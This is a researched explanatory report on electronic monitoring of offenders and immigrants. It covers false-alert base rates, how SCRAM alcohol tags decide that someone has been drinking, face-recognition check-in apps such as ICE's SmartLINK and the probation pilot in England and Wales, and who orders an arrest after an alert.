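- False alerts: 2,970 × 0.05 = 148.5, or about 149.
- All alerts: 149 + 30 = 179.
- False-alert share: 149 ÷ 179 = 83%.

A wearer who keeps the rules has a 5% chance of setting off a false alert on a given day. Yet when an officer opens an alert from that day and knows nothing else, there is an 83% chance that the wearer did nothing wrong. This figure is so much higher because compliant wearers outnumber the others by 99 to 1, so even 5% of them is more people than all those who broke the rules. The proportion of wearers who truly break the rules is called the base rate, and forgetting it is a common mistake in reading medical tests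 as well.

Changing one or two of the assumptions shows what the false-alert share depends on.

| Scenario | Wearers | True breaches | Breaches caught | Compliant wearers who trigger an alert | False alerts | False-alert share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3,000 | 30 | 30 | 5% | 149 | 83% |
| Ten times as many breaches | 3,000 | 300 | 300 | 5% | 135 | 31% |
| 3,000 extra wearers, all compliant | 6,000 | 30 | 30 | 5% | 299 | 91% |
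| Less sensitive monitors | 3,000 | 30 | 15 | 2.5% | 74 | 83% |

In the second scenario, most alerts are true because more people are breaking the rules, not because the monitors have improved. In the third, the agency also monitors people who were never going to break the rules, so each alert is weaker evidence of a violation. The same is likely when any agency starts monitoring low-risk people.

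The less sensitive monitors miss half of all breaches, but their false-alert share is the same as in the original example, because the calculation uses only the alerts that went out and a missed breach produces no alert. A share of 83% could come from monitors that catch every breach or from monitors that miss half of them. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing from the Chicago figure about a victim's safety or whether monitoring works.

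The close match between 83% and the lab's "more than 80%" is not evidence that Cook County's error rate was 5%, because many combinations of numbers give the same share. The real programme also generated thousands of alerts a day, not 179, so many of its wearers must have triggered several.

Even at a false-alert rate of 5% a day, 79% of compliant wearers would have at least one false alert within 30 days, if all faced the same risk each day, independently of the day before. Bobock's experience suggests that the risk is far from equal. Some people probably have a false alert every night while others go months without one, and an average doesn't show this variation.

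### What agencies do not count

None of the agencies in this section has published how often a compliant wearer triggers a false alert or how many real breaches go undetected. Those two figures would settle most of this argument. They can't be calculated from alert records alone, because someone has to know independently where the wearer was. An agency could measure both by putting monitors on volunteers in a range of homes, having them keep and break a curfew on a known timetable, and comparing the alerts with the timetable. This would cost little compared with answering 450 alerts a day.

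Some agencies have lacked basic totals. Wisconsin's corrections department told Wisconsin Watch, an investigative newsroom, that it kept no statistics on how many alerts its GPS devices triggered or how often alerts led to jail. It had not audited the programme either. In Cook County, nobody knew how often staff rang people about alerts, because the call-centre contractor said it could not separate calls to people the sheriff monitored from calls to people elsewhere. Citizens for Juvenile Justice found that Massachusetts's reliance on private companies made it harder for its probation service to collect data on monitored people and share it with the public.

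### The reply from vendors and agencies

*A Review of Electronic Monitoring Research*, published by BI Incorporated, a company that sells monitors, describes the technology as "proven reliable". But in Law Officer's *Some electronic monitoring alarms go unchecked*, manufacturers stress that they never intended the devices to be foolproof. On that view, an alert is a reason to check on someone, and a false alert is a nuisance that a phone call clears up.

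Agencies say that most false alerts end without an arrest, and they are almost certainly right. Federal officials told GAO that they do not treat a late return caused by traffic or public transport as a violation. Jeremey Johnson, a Cook County wearer who posted more than 150 videos of false alarms and violations, received calls in the early morning hours almost every night in February 2021. Most of these calls ended with staff attributing the alarm to a glitch or an automatic message.

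In Mississippi, too, alerts seem to have far outnumbered returns to prison. About 856 people a year left the state's house-arrest programme between 2017 and 2021, and around 140 of them (16.4%) failed to complete it. In late 2022, key alerts were arriving at a rate of about 166,000 a year. The periods differ, and house arrest accounts for only part of the state's monitoring. But even ten times as many returns to prison would amount to fewer than one for every hundred alerts.

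This is a fair reason not to equate 80% false alerts with 80% wrongful arrests, but it is a less convincing defence of the alerts themselves. Officers cleared Bobock's alerts too, but only after handcuffing him, and once they walked him down the street in cuffs to find a better signal. Even rare review errors add up when there are many alerts. If reviewers in the illustrative programme correctly dismissed 99% of the 149 daily false alerts, they would still pass on more than 500 a year as real breaches.

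Michael Matthews was one wearer whose case got that far. According to WTTW News' *Designed to Reduce Cook County Jail Population, Electronic Monitoring System May Produce False Readings*, a Cook County judge revoked his bond in December 2021 over reported absences and sent him back to jail. Harkins, who represented him, said the judge had refused to watch videos that showed him at home. Prosecutors withdrew their petition the following March, after WTTW's story appeared. They said they had acted in good faith once they saw the video, but Harkins said they had had the video since December.

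## How does an alcohol sensor decide that someone has been drinking?

In transdermal monitoring, an ankle sensor measures the alcohol vapour just above the skin, usually every half hour. Software and analysts then infer from the shape of the resulting curve whether the wearer drank. Wearers can sometimes disprove a location alert with a video, as Michael Matthews eventually did in Cook County, but it is much harder for them to prove that they didn't drink on a particular evening a month earlier.

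### From the drink to the reading

About 1% of the alcohol a person drinks leaves the body through the skin. *Biomonitoring for Improving Alcohol Consumption Surveys* describes how SCRAM, the main device on the market, measures it. A rubber muff encloses a small area of skin at the ankle. Alcohol vapour inside the muff reacts in a fuel cell to produce an electric current, which the device uses to report a transdermal alcohol concentration (TAC), a percentage on the same scale as blood alcohol.

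In England and Wales, an alcohol tag takes a reading every 30 minutes. The wearer must be within 10 metres of a base station at a set time each day so that the tag can send its readings, according to *Alcohol Monitoring on Licence* (Youle, Rolls and Foster, 2025), a justice ministry evaluation of tags on released prisoners. The battery lasts about 90 days, so wearers avoid the daily charging that causes many breaches with GPS tags. About 22% of the wearers in the evaluation had a confirmed violation, compared with 72% in a pilot in England and Wales that used GPS and radio-frequency tags on domestic abusers.

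Skin alcohol readings lag behind blood alcohol, rising about one and a half to two hours after drinking, according to *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology*. In *The kinetics of transdermal ethanol exchange*, Anderson and Hlastala (2005) modelled the process mathematically and found that the outermost layer of skin holds a higher concentration of alcohol than the blood while the body is clearing it. A breath test and an ankle reading taken at the same time can therefore disagree even when both devices work properly.

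### The vendor's rules

When the fuel cell detects alcohol, the tag generates an alert, and analysts at SCRAM Systems check the curve against a fixed list of rules. The High Court's *R (Nguyen) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2025), a ruling on a disputed return to prison, sets the list out. To count as drinking, an event must meet all six:

1. TAC starts at zero, meaning two consecutive readings of 0.000%.
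2. It reaches a peak.
3. It returns to zero, again for two consecutive readings.
4. It rises by less than 0.100% per hour.
5. It falls by no more than 0.035% per hour.
6. The event passes an "Environmental Contaminant Test".

The limits on how fast readings can rise and fall are based on how the body handles alcohol. Alcohol from a drink passes through the gut, blood and skin before it reaches the sensor, and the body takes hours to clear it. Vapour from a spray reaches the sensor at once and soon disperses.

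Under Rule 3, analysts cannot confirm a drinking event until the alcohol has gone, so the tag is of little use for stopping someone while they are drunk. An officer can still act on the pattern later.

### One curve that passes and one that fails

The first curve below shows readings from the tag of Thu Van Nguyen, the prisoner in the High Court case, on 14 and 15 December 2024. The second is a made-up example of what might happen if a wearer spilled hand sanitiser near the device.

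| | Nguyen's tag | Invented spill |
|---|---|---|
| Last zero before the rise | 11:35 | 14:00 |
| Peak | 0.064% at 16:13 | 0.090% at 14:30 |
| Back to zero | 02:59 | 15:30 |
| Rate of rise (limit 0.100) | 0.014% per hour | 0.180% per hour |
| Rate of fall (limit 0.035) | 0.006% per hour | 0.090% per hour |
| Result | Passes both limits | Fails both limits |

The rates in Nguyen's report match the peak divided by the hours taken to rise or fall. His curve rose to its peak of 0.064 in 4 hours 38 minutes (0.064 ÷ 4.63 = 0.014) and fell in 10 hours 46 minutes (0.064 ÷ 10.77 = 0.006). The same calculation gives the vendor's figures for his two other confirmed events.

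Averages, however, hide sudden jumps. Someone who works among sprays all afternoon might produce a series of small spikes whose average rise is as slow as a drinker's. The speed limits also exclude few weak exposures. If a whiff of cleaning fluid produces one reading of 0.015% between two zeros, the rise and the fall are each 0.030% per hour, and both pass. A minimum peak of 0.02% would exclude such isolated readings, because any below 0.02% would miss the minimum and any at or above it would fall to zero too fast in half an hour, but the list in the judgment contains no minimum.

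In both situations, the outcome depends entirely on the contaminant test. The judgment does not explain how that test works, so an outsider cannot tell from it how well the test distinguishes a long shift in a salon from a few drinks.

### Sprays, pubs and barber shops

During the 2026 football World Cup, about 7,300 people in England and Wales were due to be on alcohol tags, according to The Spirits Business' *UK gov uses tags to detect criminal drinking*. The government claimed that the tags could distinguish drinking from merely being in a pub.

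Nguyen's case gives some idea of how often events can fail the contaminant test. He was a barber, and his manager stated that the shop constantly used products containing ethanol, methanol or similar chemicals. A SCRAM analyst reviewed the tag's data and found 32 events between 24 April 2024 and 2 January 2025 that had failed the test, compared with three that the company had confirmed as drinking. Nguyen had started at the shop only in November, so some of the 32 may have had another cause.

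This can be read as the filter working 32 times, but a wearer exposed this often needs it to be right every time. If all 35 events had been contamination, a failure rate of about 9% would have produced the three confirmed ones. The curves give the vendor's explanation some support. Each took more than five and a half hours to fall and reached zero between 2 and 3:15 in the morning, when vapour from a day's work would normally have dispersed.

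### How accurate is the sensor?

In 2013 the vendor, SCRAM Systems, analysed its own data and calculated a false-positive rate of 0.14%, which the justice ministry cited in the Nguyen case. The judgment does not state what the 0.14% is a percentage of. If it is the share of confirmed events that are false, about one in 700 confirmed events is wrong. If it is a sober wearer's daily chance of a false event, that person would have about a 9% chance of at least one over 67 days. That was the average length of a court-ordered alcohol tag in an analysis of 1,987 orders reported in the Sentencing Academy's *Effectiveness Bulletin AAMR* (2025).

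Academic studies report worse results. In *Field and laboratory alcohol detection with 2 types of transdermal devices* (Marques and McKnight, 2009), 22 people wore sensors for two to six weeks and tested their own breath whenever they drank. They had 271 drinking episodes that raised their blood alcohol to at least 0.02%, including 60 on measured doses in a laboratory. SCRAM registered at least 0.02% in 57% of the episodes, a lower reading in another 22%, and no alcohol in about one in five. A competing wrist device detected only 24%, largely because it often failed to record.

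*Accuracy of Wearable Transdermal Alcohol Sensors*, a systematic review, reports a much better result from an experiment by Dougherty and colleagues, who counted any peak of 0.011% or more as drinking. Sensitivity, the share of actual drinking that the method detects, was 98.6%. Specificity, the share of sober cases that it correctly identifies as sober, was 95%. The lower threshold probably explains part of the gap between the 98.6% and the 57%, because many of the episodes that Marques and McKnight counted as missed did produce a small reading.

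A specificity of 95% means one false positive in every 20 sober cases, far more than the vendor's figure. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Dougherty and colleagues looked only at the height of the peak and the vendor's other rules should remove some errors. People have started to quote the experiment as if it were a broader finding. *Phosphatidylethanol vs Transdermal Alcohol Monitoring for Detecting Alcohol Consumption Among Adults*, for example, attributes the same 98.6% and 95% to a review of 19 studies.

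SCRAM's analyst told the High Court that the device had been the subject of more than 30 peer-reviewed studies and 26 other independent evaluations. This count does not separate studies the company paid for from the rest. Studies of whether the sensor can detect a beer also do not establish how often analysts wrongly confirm drinking by people under supervision.

Youle and colleagues studied conditions closer to everyday use, but they collected accounts and did not measure errors. Probation officers described wearers who admitted drinking, in one case every day, while the tag showed nothing. Others described alerts that wearers denied. One resident of supervised housing said that staff had breathalysed him on both days in question and recorded zero. Those readings are useful evidence in his favour, but the evaluation does not give the times of the tests, and a zero reading before or after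 an evening's drinking would prove little.

Officers often have to judge such disputes without understanding the evidence. Youle and colleagues surveyed 83 officers. Sixty were confident about how to respond to a drinking event or tampering, but only 19 found the tag's data easy to understand. Of reading the graphs, one wrote, "I have absolutely no idea, neither do my colleagues."

### Breath tests with a photograph

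Some agencies use a portable breath tester instead. Massachusetts gives people a SCRAM device that tests their breath at scheduled times, records their location and photographs them. Software compares the photograph with one taken at enrolment to stop someone else from taking the test. The Massachusetts State Auditor's *Office of the Commissioner of Probation* (2021) lists the triggers for an alert: a missed test, a result that has not arrived within 90 minutes, a reading above the permitted level, a suspected attempt to cheat, or a passed test in which the face does not match. Face-matching errors, which also affect check-in apps, can therefore trigger an alert about someone who is sober.

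A breath test measures alcohol in the body at that moment, without the delay of measuring through the skin, and hairspray on someone's ankle cannot affect it. When there is a problem with a test, staff at the state's monitoring centre phone the wearer and can ask for another immediately, which the ankle sensor does not allow. If they cannot resolve the alert, it can lead to a warrant.

The wearer has to blow into the device at every scheduled time, and someone who knows the schedule may be able to drink between tests. Massachusetts recorded 605,425 alerts from these devices in the two years to June 2020, when 5,887 people used them, or about 100 each. Many of those alerts may not have involved alcohol, since a flat battery or a faulty device can cause a missed test.

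### Prison on a disputed reading

Most confirmed violations do not send anyone to prison. Youle and colleagues counted 4,053 confirmed violations among the 4,961 tagging orders that ended in 2023, and about three-quarters of the violations were for drinking. Officers began a recall, the return of a released prisoner to custody, in response to 240 of them (5.9%). Nguyen, however, was sent back to prison twice. He challenged both decisions, with opposite outcomes.

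He was serving a life sentence for a murder he committed after drinking, and his release conditions banned alcohol. The ministry first recalled him in February 2023, after a confirmed drinking event and two later tamper alerts. He had already received a warning for the drinking event. He denied both drinking and tampering. His solicitor cited a blood test consistent with abstinence and suggested that a faulty tag, or rice wine in his mother's cooking, might explain the readings.

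In March 2024 the Parole Board ruled the recall unlawful. Nobody had shown the board how the readings related to an amount of alcohol, and it saw no evidence that officials had properly pursued his doubts about the tag with the company. "A device reading is not a substitute for thorough decision making," it wrote. He was released that April after 14 months in prison.

In December 2024 Nguyen's tag recorded three more events. His probation officer at first noticed only the last, and on 31 December she sent him a warning letter stating that recall was unnecessary. On 9 January 2025 she found the other two in her holiday backlog, and this time she questioned the vendor. A SCRAM analyst sent her a chart linking transdermal alcohol concentration (TAC) to drinks for a typical 180-pound man and assured her by phone that trained staff had checked every alert. She recommended recall, and the ministry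 returned Nguyen to prison on 15 January.

Her report put each episode at five to seven units of alcohol, although the chart suggested one to four for the third. It also left out the Parole Board's ruling, an omission the High Court called surprising. Nguyen's lawyers argued that these failures made the recall unfair and irrational. The ministry replied that the officer had investigated, that the earlier recall was irrelevant to whether Nguyen drank in December, and that the exact quantity did not matter because he was banned from drinking any alcohol.

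The High Court dismissed his claim in July 2025. It held that the three readings, together with the vendor's explanation, gave the ministry reasonable grounds to find a breach. Reasonable grounds is a much lower standard than the proof required at a criminal trial. The judge also accepted that the risk to the public made recall necessary, given the part alcohol had played in the murder. He declined to treat a statement from another SCRAM analyst as expert evidence because the ministry had not sought permission for it.

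The ruling is reasonable about speed, since officials who suspect that a man with this history is drinking cannot wait for a full trial of the equipment. It is weaker on whether the alert was independently checked, because the officer's extra investigation was to ask the vendor whether its own device was right. The judge acknowledged that it was unclear what the vendor's "routine diagnostics" involved, but neither side had asked. He also held that officials could not be faulted for ignoring contamination, because Nguyen had not raised it before the recall. Yet the 32 contamination events were in SCRAM's data, and the company's review of them reached the court only after Nguyen was back in prison.

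The judge also noted that Nguyen had offered no test to support his denial. His officer found the 14 December alert 26 days later, when a breath test would have been useless. Even a prompt call would rarely help, because analysts confirm an event only after the alcohol has gone. A blood test for phosphatidylethanol would be more useful, because this substance forms when people drink and stays in the blood much longer than alcohol does. Researchers have run the test on finger-prick samples alongside SCRAM, and a probation service could offer it as soon as a wearer disputes an alert.

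## How can a check-in app lead to detention?

Unlike an ankle monitor, which takes readings automatically, a check-in app needs the supervised person to respond on a working phone with a face or voice that the software recognises. If the phone or the recognition fails, the agency may record a missed check-in for someone who tried to complete it. People can also be detained at a check-in they complete successfully, because officials may want to arrest them for another reason.

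### From the prompt to the record

The largest deployment of a check-in app is ICE's use of SmartLINK, which began in 2018. BI Incorporated, the monitor manufacturer, runs the app for the agency.

A check-in starts with a prompt on the phone. The prompt can come at any time, according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. BI's parent company, GEO Group (2026), told investors that the check-ins are predetermined. These descriptions could both be true if the company sets a schedule that the user never sees.

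The user then has a limited time to respond. A short time limit makes it harder to pass the phone to a friend, but it also penalises people who are driving or working on a production line when the prompt arrives.

Next, the user takes a selfie. The software converts the selfie and a stored photograph into two sets of numbers and scores their similarity. The user passes if the score reaches a threshold. Some people instead answer a call through the app, and the software compares their speech with a voiceprint, a stored numerical record of their voice.

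Raising the threshold makes the software reject more genuine users, who may look tired, unshaven or badly lit, while lowering it makes the software accept more stand-ins. An agency that worries mainly about cheating will choose a high threshold, so the software will wrongly reject more honest users.

The app also records the phone's location at check-in. According to the US government's privacy assessment of SmartLINK, the app can collect a location only when the user checks in or logs in, though critics quoted by Coda Story are not convinced that it is technically limited to this. If the assessment is right, the app gives officers the user's location only at those moments, whereas an ankle monitor tracks the wearer continuously.

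Each check-in produces a short record of the time, the place, and whether the person passed or failed. If the person misses a check-in, the record contains only the time they missed it.

### When the phone, the match or the location fails

A missed check-in leaves the same blank record whether the person ignored the prompt, had a flat battery or was in a warehouse with no signal. To tell these apart, an officer would need to know whether the prompt reached the phone and whether the phone tried to reply. Server logs might show whether the prompt arrived, but any record of an attempted reply may exist only on the phone.

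Some people have SmartLINK on a phone that the programme issued. Kocher reports in *Trump Administration Orders Massive Expansion of GPS Ankle Monitors for Immigrants* that these phones cannot browse the internet or make personal calls. Anyone who also wants an ordinary phone therefore has to keep two phones charged.

*Meet SmartLINK, the App Tracking Nearly a Quarter Million Immigrants* (The Markup, 2022) quotes a Honduran woman whose app malfunctioned and who feared a visit from immigration officers. She asked, "what will I say, what will I do?" Part of her difficulty was that a person can rarely prove afterwards that an app froze. A timestamped screenshot would help, if she thought to take one and the phone still responded.

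A false rejection by the matching software leaves better evidence, because the person answered in time and there is a picture. An officer can usually resolve it in seconds by comparing the picture with the stored photograph, provided that the picture was kept and someone looks at it. Voice checks are harder to review, since an officer who has never spoken to the person has little to compare the recording with, and a cold or a poor line can change how anyone sounds.

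In the third kind of failure, the app recognises the person's face but records the wrong location. An officer who sees a stray reading from an ankle monitor can compare it with the readings before and after, and a position that jumps across a river and back within a minute is obviously an error. An app check-in produces a single reading, so the officer can't make that comparison. But the app also has fewer chances to get the location wrong, because a weekly check-in takes one reading a week while a monitor that records every minute takes 10,080.

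### How a 0.5% rejection rate adds up

Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly rejects 0.5% of genuine attempts and that a person checks in once a week. The chance of passing all 52 check-ins in a year is 0.995^52, or about 77%, which leaves a 23% chance of at least one false rejection. ICE data from March 2025 showed that people had been in the programme for 651 days on average. Over those 93 weeks, the chance rises to 37%.

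About 154,000 people were using SmartLINK in mid-2025. If they all checked in weekly at this error rate, the software would wrongly reject about 770 attempts every week.

Letting people try again reduces this risk, but how much depends on why the first attempt failed. If the two attempts are independent, as when someone blinked, the chance of failing both is 0.005 × 0.005, and the yearly risk drops from 23% to about 0.1%. But a scratched lens or a ten-year-old reference photograph will affect the second selfie too. If 80% of people rejected once are rejected again, the yearly risk falls only to 19%. People who are rejected twice for such reasons need a new reference photograph, or a person to look at the old one.

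An average can also hide large differences between users. Suppose the software's false rejection rate is 0.2% for five-sixths of users and 2% for the other sixth. The overall rate is still 0.5%, but the chance of at least one false rejection within a year is 10% for someone in the larger group and 65% for someone in the smaller group.

As with ankle-monitor alerts, most mismatches would be false if cheating is rare. If stand-ins attempt one in every 1,000 check-ins and the software rejects them all, there will be about five false rejections for each correct one.

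### Whose faces does the software get wrong?

Skin colour, age and image quality all affect these errors. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of 189 face-recognition algorithms. The largest differences between groups were in false matches, where the software accepts the wrong person. With good photographs, many algorithms made these mistakes far more often for people from Africa and East Asia than for people from Eastern Europe, in some comparisons by a factor of 100. Rates were also higher for women, and for the youngest and oldest people. In a check-in app, a false match lets a stand-in through rather than getting an honest user into trouble.

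False rejections varied less, and the pattern changed with the quality of the picture. In police mugshots, which are taken with standard lighting, Black and white people had the lowest rejection rates. In poorer images from border crossings, the software wrongly rejected people born in Africa and the Caribbean more often, especially older people. A selfie taken at night in a parked van is closer in quality to a border photograph than to a mugshot, so an agency cannot assume that a vendor's results from good photographs will hold for its own users.

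These algorithms are now old and the best current ones make fewer mistakes, so the 2019 error rates don't indicate SmartLINK's. The test does show that an agency should measure false rejections by group, among its own users on their own phones.

### SmartLINK and the return to ankle monitors

The Markup reported that SmartLINK grew from fewer than 6,000 users in September 2019 to more than 230,000 in June 2022, when its users made up over 80% of the people in ICE's supervision programme. By the summer of 2025, the app had about 154,000 users, while 24,600 people were on ankle monitors, 2,750 wore GPS wrist devices and 1,200 reported by telephone, according to Kocher.

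By August 2026, GEO Group was reporting about 184,000 people in the programme, with 54,000 on ankle monitors. That leaves no more than 130,000 on the app, and probably somewhat fewer, since some people use other technology. The size of the programme has hardly changed, so ICE has mostly been moving people from one device to another.

All these counts depend on the contractor's records, which have been badly wrong before. In late 2022 ICE's published figures showed ankle monitors rising to 56,805. The government later told Kocher that the true number was closer to 8,000. TRAC (2023) obtained the contractor's person-by-person report and found that it matched the wrong totals exactly, so the individual entries were wrong too. About one in nine people BI had listed as monitored had no technology at all. The contractor recorded the wrong device for tens of thousands of people over several months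 without ICE noticing, so ICE should be slow to treat the contractor's record of one person's missed selfie as conclusive.

The move back to ankle monitors follows from the June 2025 memo, which told staff to use them "whenever possible". According to a legal complaint summarised in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE expands use of ankle monitors for immigrants in Alternatives to Detention*, the memo also moved people with a final order of removal (a decision that they must leave the country) from virtual to in-person check-ins. It barred staff from releasing people on two common kinds of supervision order without some form of monitoring technology. Pregnant women were to have wrist devices.

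The complaint in *O. v. Helland*, filed in June 2026, argues that immigration law and ICE's own long-standing policy require the agency to assess each person individually before setting their conditions of release. An instruction to use one device whenever possible leaves little room for such an assessment. According to the complaint, the number of people on ankle monitors nearly tripled after the memo, while the programme's size stayed stable. Medill on the Hill, a student news service in Washington, found in ICE's February 2026 figures that the increase varied by region. Kocher gives the example of Paola, who, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, had fled an abusive husband in Honduras four years earlier. She had complied with her immigration case for years before ICE stepped up her monitoring.

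The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, defended the change by telling Scripps News' *The big and growing business of ICE ankle monitors* that officers can track people more accurately with ankle monitors than with the app. This is true in that an ankle monitor records where someone is between check-ins. But officers may not have needed that information, since Kocher puts compliance among SmartLINK users at typically over 99%.

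In written testimony to the House of Representatives' oversight committee, Hankinson (2025) reports that 70% of the people who absconded from the programme between November 2014 and December 2020 had been assigned ankle monitors. ICE used to reserve the monitors for people it considered high-risk or who had already broken the rules, so people assigned them would probably make up a high share of absconders even if the monitors were working. The figure therefore cannot show which device does more to keep people in contact.

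### Detained because of the app, or at the appointment?

One way to sort these cases is to ask whether the person would still be free if the app had worked perfectly.

Biometric Update's *Digital detention expands under the guise of compassion, report says* describes participants' accounts of malfunctioning devices and unpredictable demands to check in, and warns that a missed prompt can lead to penalties or a return to detention. The accounts, which cover GPS devices as well as apps, are evidence that this can happen, but weaker evidence of how often it does.

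For others the app makes no difference. Under the June 2025 memo, quoted in Biometric Update's *ICE's expanding use of ankle monitors ignites surveillance, privacy concerns*, staff must put a person on an ankle monitor and make them report more often "if the alien is not being arrested at the time of reporting". That condition implies that officers will arrest some people who report as told.

Moving people with removal orders to in-person check-ins also brought them into buildings where officers could arrest them, even if they had passed every selfie check for two years. The removal order gave officers a ground for arrest that had nothing to do with the app's records. Kocher also relays a Washington Post report of about 50 people waiting for tracking devices at an ICE office in Chantilly, Virginia. No alert had singled these people out, but officials said, "Everybody in here needs to either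 wear hardware or be detained."

Many real cases probably fall in between. Suppose the software wrongly rejects a man's selfie, an officer calls him in to explain, and a second officer at the office notices an old removal order and detains him. The order will be recorded as the reason, but he would have been at home that day if the software had recognised him. A count of detentions for missed check-ins would leave him out, while a count of all arrests at check-ins would include many detentions that the app did not cause.

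A false flag can also contribute to detention gradually. When ICE reserved ankle monitors for people with a record of non-compliance, a few missed check-ins could help create that record. The person would then wear a monitor that can trigger further alerts related to its strap, battery or zones.

Second attempts, better cameras and a quick review by a person would protect the man whose selfie failed, but they would not help the woman arrested at an appointment she kept.

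### The case for apps

Monitoring people by app is much cheaper than detaining them, which costs roughly $150 a day per person. Kocher lists the daily cost of the technology as $0.96 a person for SmartLINK, $2.74 for an ankle monitor and $4.50 for a wrist device. Biometric Update gives $4 for the app, presumably because that figure includes more than the software. Hankinson cites ICE's estimate of $8 a day for the whole programme, including staff.

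The comparison with detention holds only for people ICE would otherwise detain. Kocher argues that the programme mostly supervises people who would have been released anyway. If so, the app is an added expense, though a smaller one than an ankle monitor.

The app also leaves no mark on the body. The plaintiffs in the class action against ICE say that ankle monitors can cause "pain, swelling and scarring", and one declaration in the case states that the stigma makes it hard to keep a job. Coworkers can't see an app, but it can cause a different worry. A Venezuelan asylum seeker quoted by Kocher described people on SmartLINK as "always scared to be without their phone". Many people would surely still choose the app over an ankle monitor, but fewer people now get that choice because of the memo.

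A selfie can also replace an office visit, which may cost an hourly worker half a day's wages. Replacing office visits is the main attraction for probation services, which have large caseloads and too few officers.

### Remote check-ins in England and Wales

The probation service in England and Wales has also been trying a check-in app. In September 2025, the Ministry of Justice's *New remote face scanning tech to monitor offenders and cut crime* announced a pilot in four regions: the South West, the North West, the East of England, and Kent, Surrey and Sussex. People under supervision would record short videos of themselves on their own phones and answer questions about their behaviour and recent activities. If someone tried to defeat the identity check or gave a worrying answer, probation staff would get an "instant red alert".

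A year later, the Ministry of Justice's *Check-In with your probation officer (E-Supervision)*, an official transparency record, described a milder system. The service extracts a still image from a five-second video submitted by the user and sends it, with a photograph on file, to Rekognition, Amazon's face-matching software, which returns a pass or a fail. It also checks for liveness, meaning that the camera is filming a real person and not a photograph. Probation staff review every check-in, including the passes, and receive a notification of any possible mismatch. A mismatch does not stop the person from using the service. For now, only people in risk tiers D to G are eligible.

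The two documents also describe the app's purpose differently. The announcement presents it as extra surveillance on top of GPS tags and office appointments, while the transparency record presents it as a way to reduce the need for appointments. Adding the app to existing requirements gives the person being supervised another way to break the rules, whereas using it to replace appointments may remove one, since people miss appointments too.

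Staff look at every check-in, which protects against false rejections better than reviewing only the failures would, because staff who also see the passes can learn what the software's mistakes look like. But the ministry has published no error rate, and the record's entry for "model performance" is "N/A". According to the record, accuracy may vary between demographic groups and with lighting, image quality and camera position. Nobody tells Amazon about the mistakes that probation staff find. The ministry could start measuring the error rate now, since its staff already decide whether the software was right about each video.

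There is no formal appeal because, according to the ministry, the tool makes no decisions affecting access to the service. But few users would be concerned about access. Someone whose officer wrongly concludes that a friend did the check-in will worry about a warning or a return to court.

Evidence for such a dispute may also be missing. According to one part of the record, the ministry stores both the video and the still image, but according to another, the video is deleted after processing and the ministry keeps only the still. Whether the video still exists could decide a case, because five seconds of movement show much more than a single frame, which may have caught the person blinking.

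*Remote face-scanning in probation*, a response to the pilot by the criminal justice charity Revolving Doors, accepts that remote check-ins may suit people with jobs or children, but objects that they remove human contact with the officer. That contact can also help catch errors. An officer who has met someone every fortnight can recognise a face that the software rejected, and may know that the person's phone is broken before it causes a missed check-in.

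The ministry is considering adding GPS verification. Staff can correct a face mismatch by watching the video, but if the video shows someone in front of a plain wall, they cannot tell from it whether the location is wrong.

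## What happens between an alert and an arrest?

Software can flag a missed curfew within seconds, but a person with the legal power to order an arrest must decide to make one. Depending on the place, that person may be a judge, a police officer or an employee of the department that runs the monitors. Agencies also differ in how they treat unexplained alerts, and for a wearer who has done nothing wrong, this difference often matters more than who orders the arrest.

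| System | Who checks the alert | Who can order an arrest | What may follow if staff cannot explain the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal courts, pretrial | Federal officers, with a contractor's help | A judge | A report to the court |
| Massachusetts | The probation service's monitoring staff | The probation service | A warrant |
| Wisconsin | The corrections department's monitoring centre | The corrections department | Jail while the department investigates |
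| New Mexico, after hours | A monitoring unit run by the courts | The courts | A warrant |
| Cook County | The sheriff's staff and, more recently, the chief judge's office | A judge | A visit from officers, then a report to a judge |
| England and Wales, court bail | Serco's staff | The police | A police decision on whether to act |

### Staff who check alerts and order arrests

In the US federal courts, one contractor supplies the equipment and helps respond to alerts, federal officers investigate them day and night, and a judge decides whether to issue a warrant for a defendant awaiting trial. The officers' workload has grown. GAO counted 12,287 people on pretrial monitors in 2022, up from 9,496 in 2018, and the number on GPS rose by about half. The courts' Administrative Office was not tracking how long officers took to handle certain alerts, so it could not tell whether their checks were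 becoming slower or more hurried.

In Massachusetts, the probation service both checks the alerts and issues the warrants. *Ankle bracelet breakdown* (Adam, Aparicio and colleagues, 2015), an investigation by journalism students in Boston, describes a man on probation whose monitor lost its signal at about nine in the evening. Monitoring staff phoned him at home and asked him to go outside, and he also tried charging the device. He said they concluded that it was broken and told him to collect a new one in the morning. An hour later police arrived with a warrant, and he spent the night in jail. If his account is right, the probation service issued the warrant even though the staff had correctly diagnosed the fault.

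The service issued 136 warrants for people on ankle monitors in March 2013 and 626 in October 2014. It attributed the rise to growth in the number of wearers, but the number of wearers would have had to more than quadruple in 19 months to explain all of it. With about 3,000 people on monitors, the October 2014 figure is roughly one warrant for every five wearers.

At a hearing in March 2015, Judge Heidi Brieger said that at least five or six people who had not broken any rules had stayed in jail until officers brought them to her courtroom. She stopped ordering monitors until someone fixed the problem. Brieger is now chief justice of the state's Trial Court, which includes the probation service.

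Wisconsin's Department of Corrections can jail a wearer for up to three working days, and sometimes longer, while it investigates an alert, according to the Wisconsin Center for Investigative Journalism's *State GPS Monitoring Has Huge Problems* (2018). "There is no such thing as a 'false alert,'" a department spokesman told its reporters. He argued that state law requires continuous tracking, so a wearer goes into custody if the monitoring centre cannot resolve an alert. By that reasoning, the department can jail a wearer even if the phone network caused the loss of contact.

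In 2017, Cody McCormick, who had been convicted of a sexual offence, was living in his grandmother's house in rural Wisconsin, where mobile reception was poor. Police found him where he was supposed to be and still took him to jail for about three days. He lost his job at his family's restaurant. Brian Schmidt, the sheriff of a thinly populated northern county, told reporters that he had once refused to jail a man in similar circumstances, although the state had requested the arrest. Whether a wearer goes to jail can therefore depend on whether the responding officer is willing to ignore the state's request.

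New Mexico's courts also have a default response for defendants awaiting trial, but their staff do more before it applies. The Albuquerque Journal's *Data show 94% of New Mexicans on GPS monitor follow the rules* describes the unit that takes over when the courthouses close. One employee decides whether to investigate an alert. If someone has cut off a device, let the battery die or entered an exclusion zone, the staff try several ways of reaching the defendant and, if necessary, contact the victim. If they cannot reach the defendant, the alert leads to an arrest warrant.

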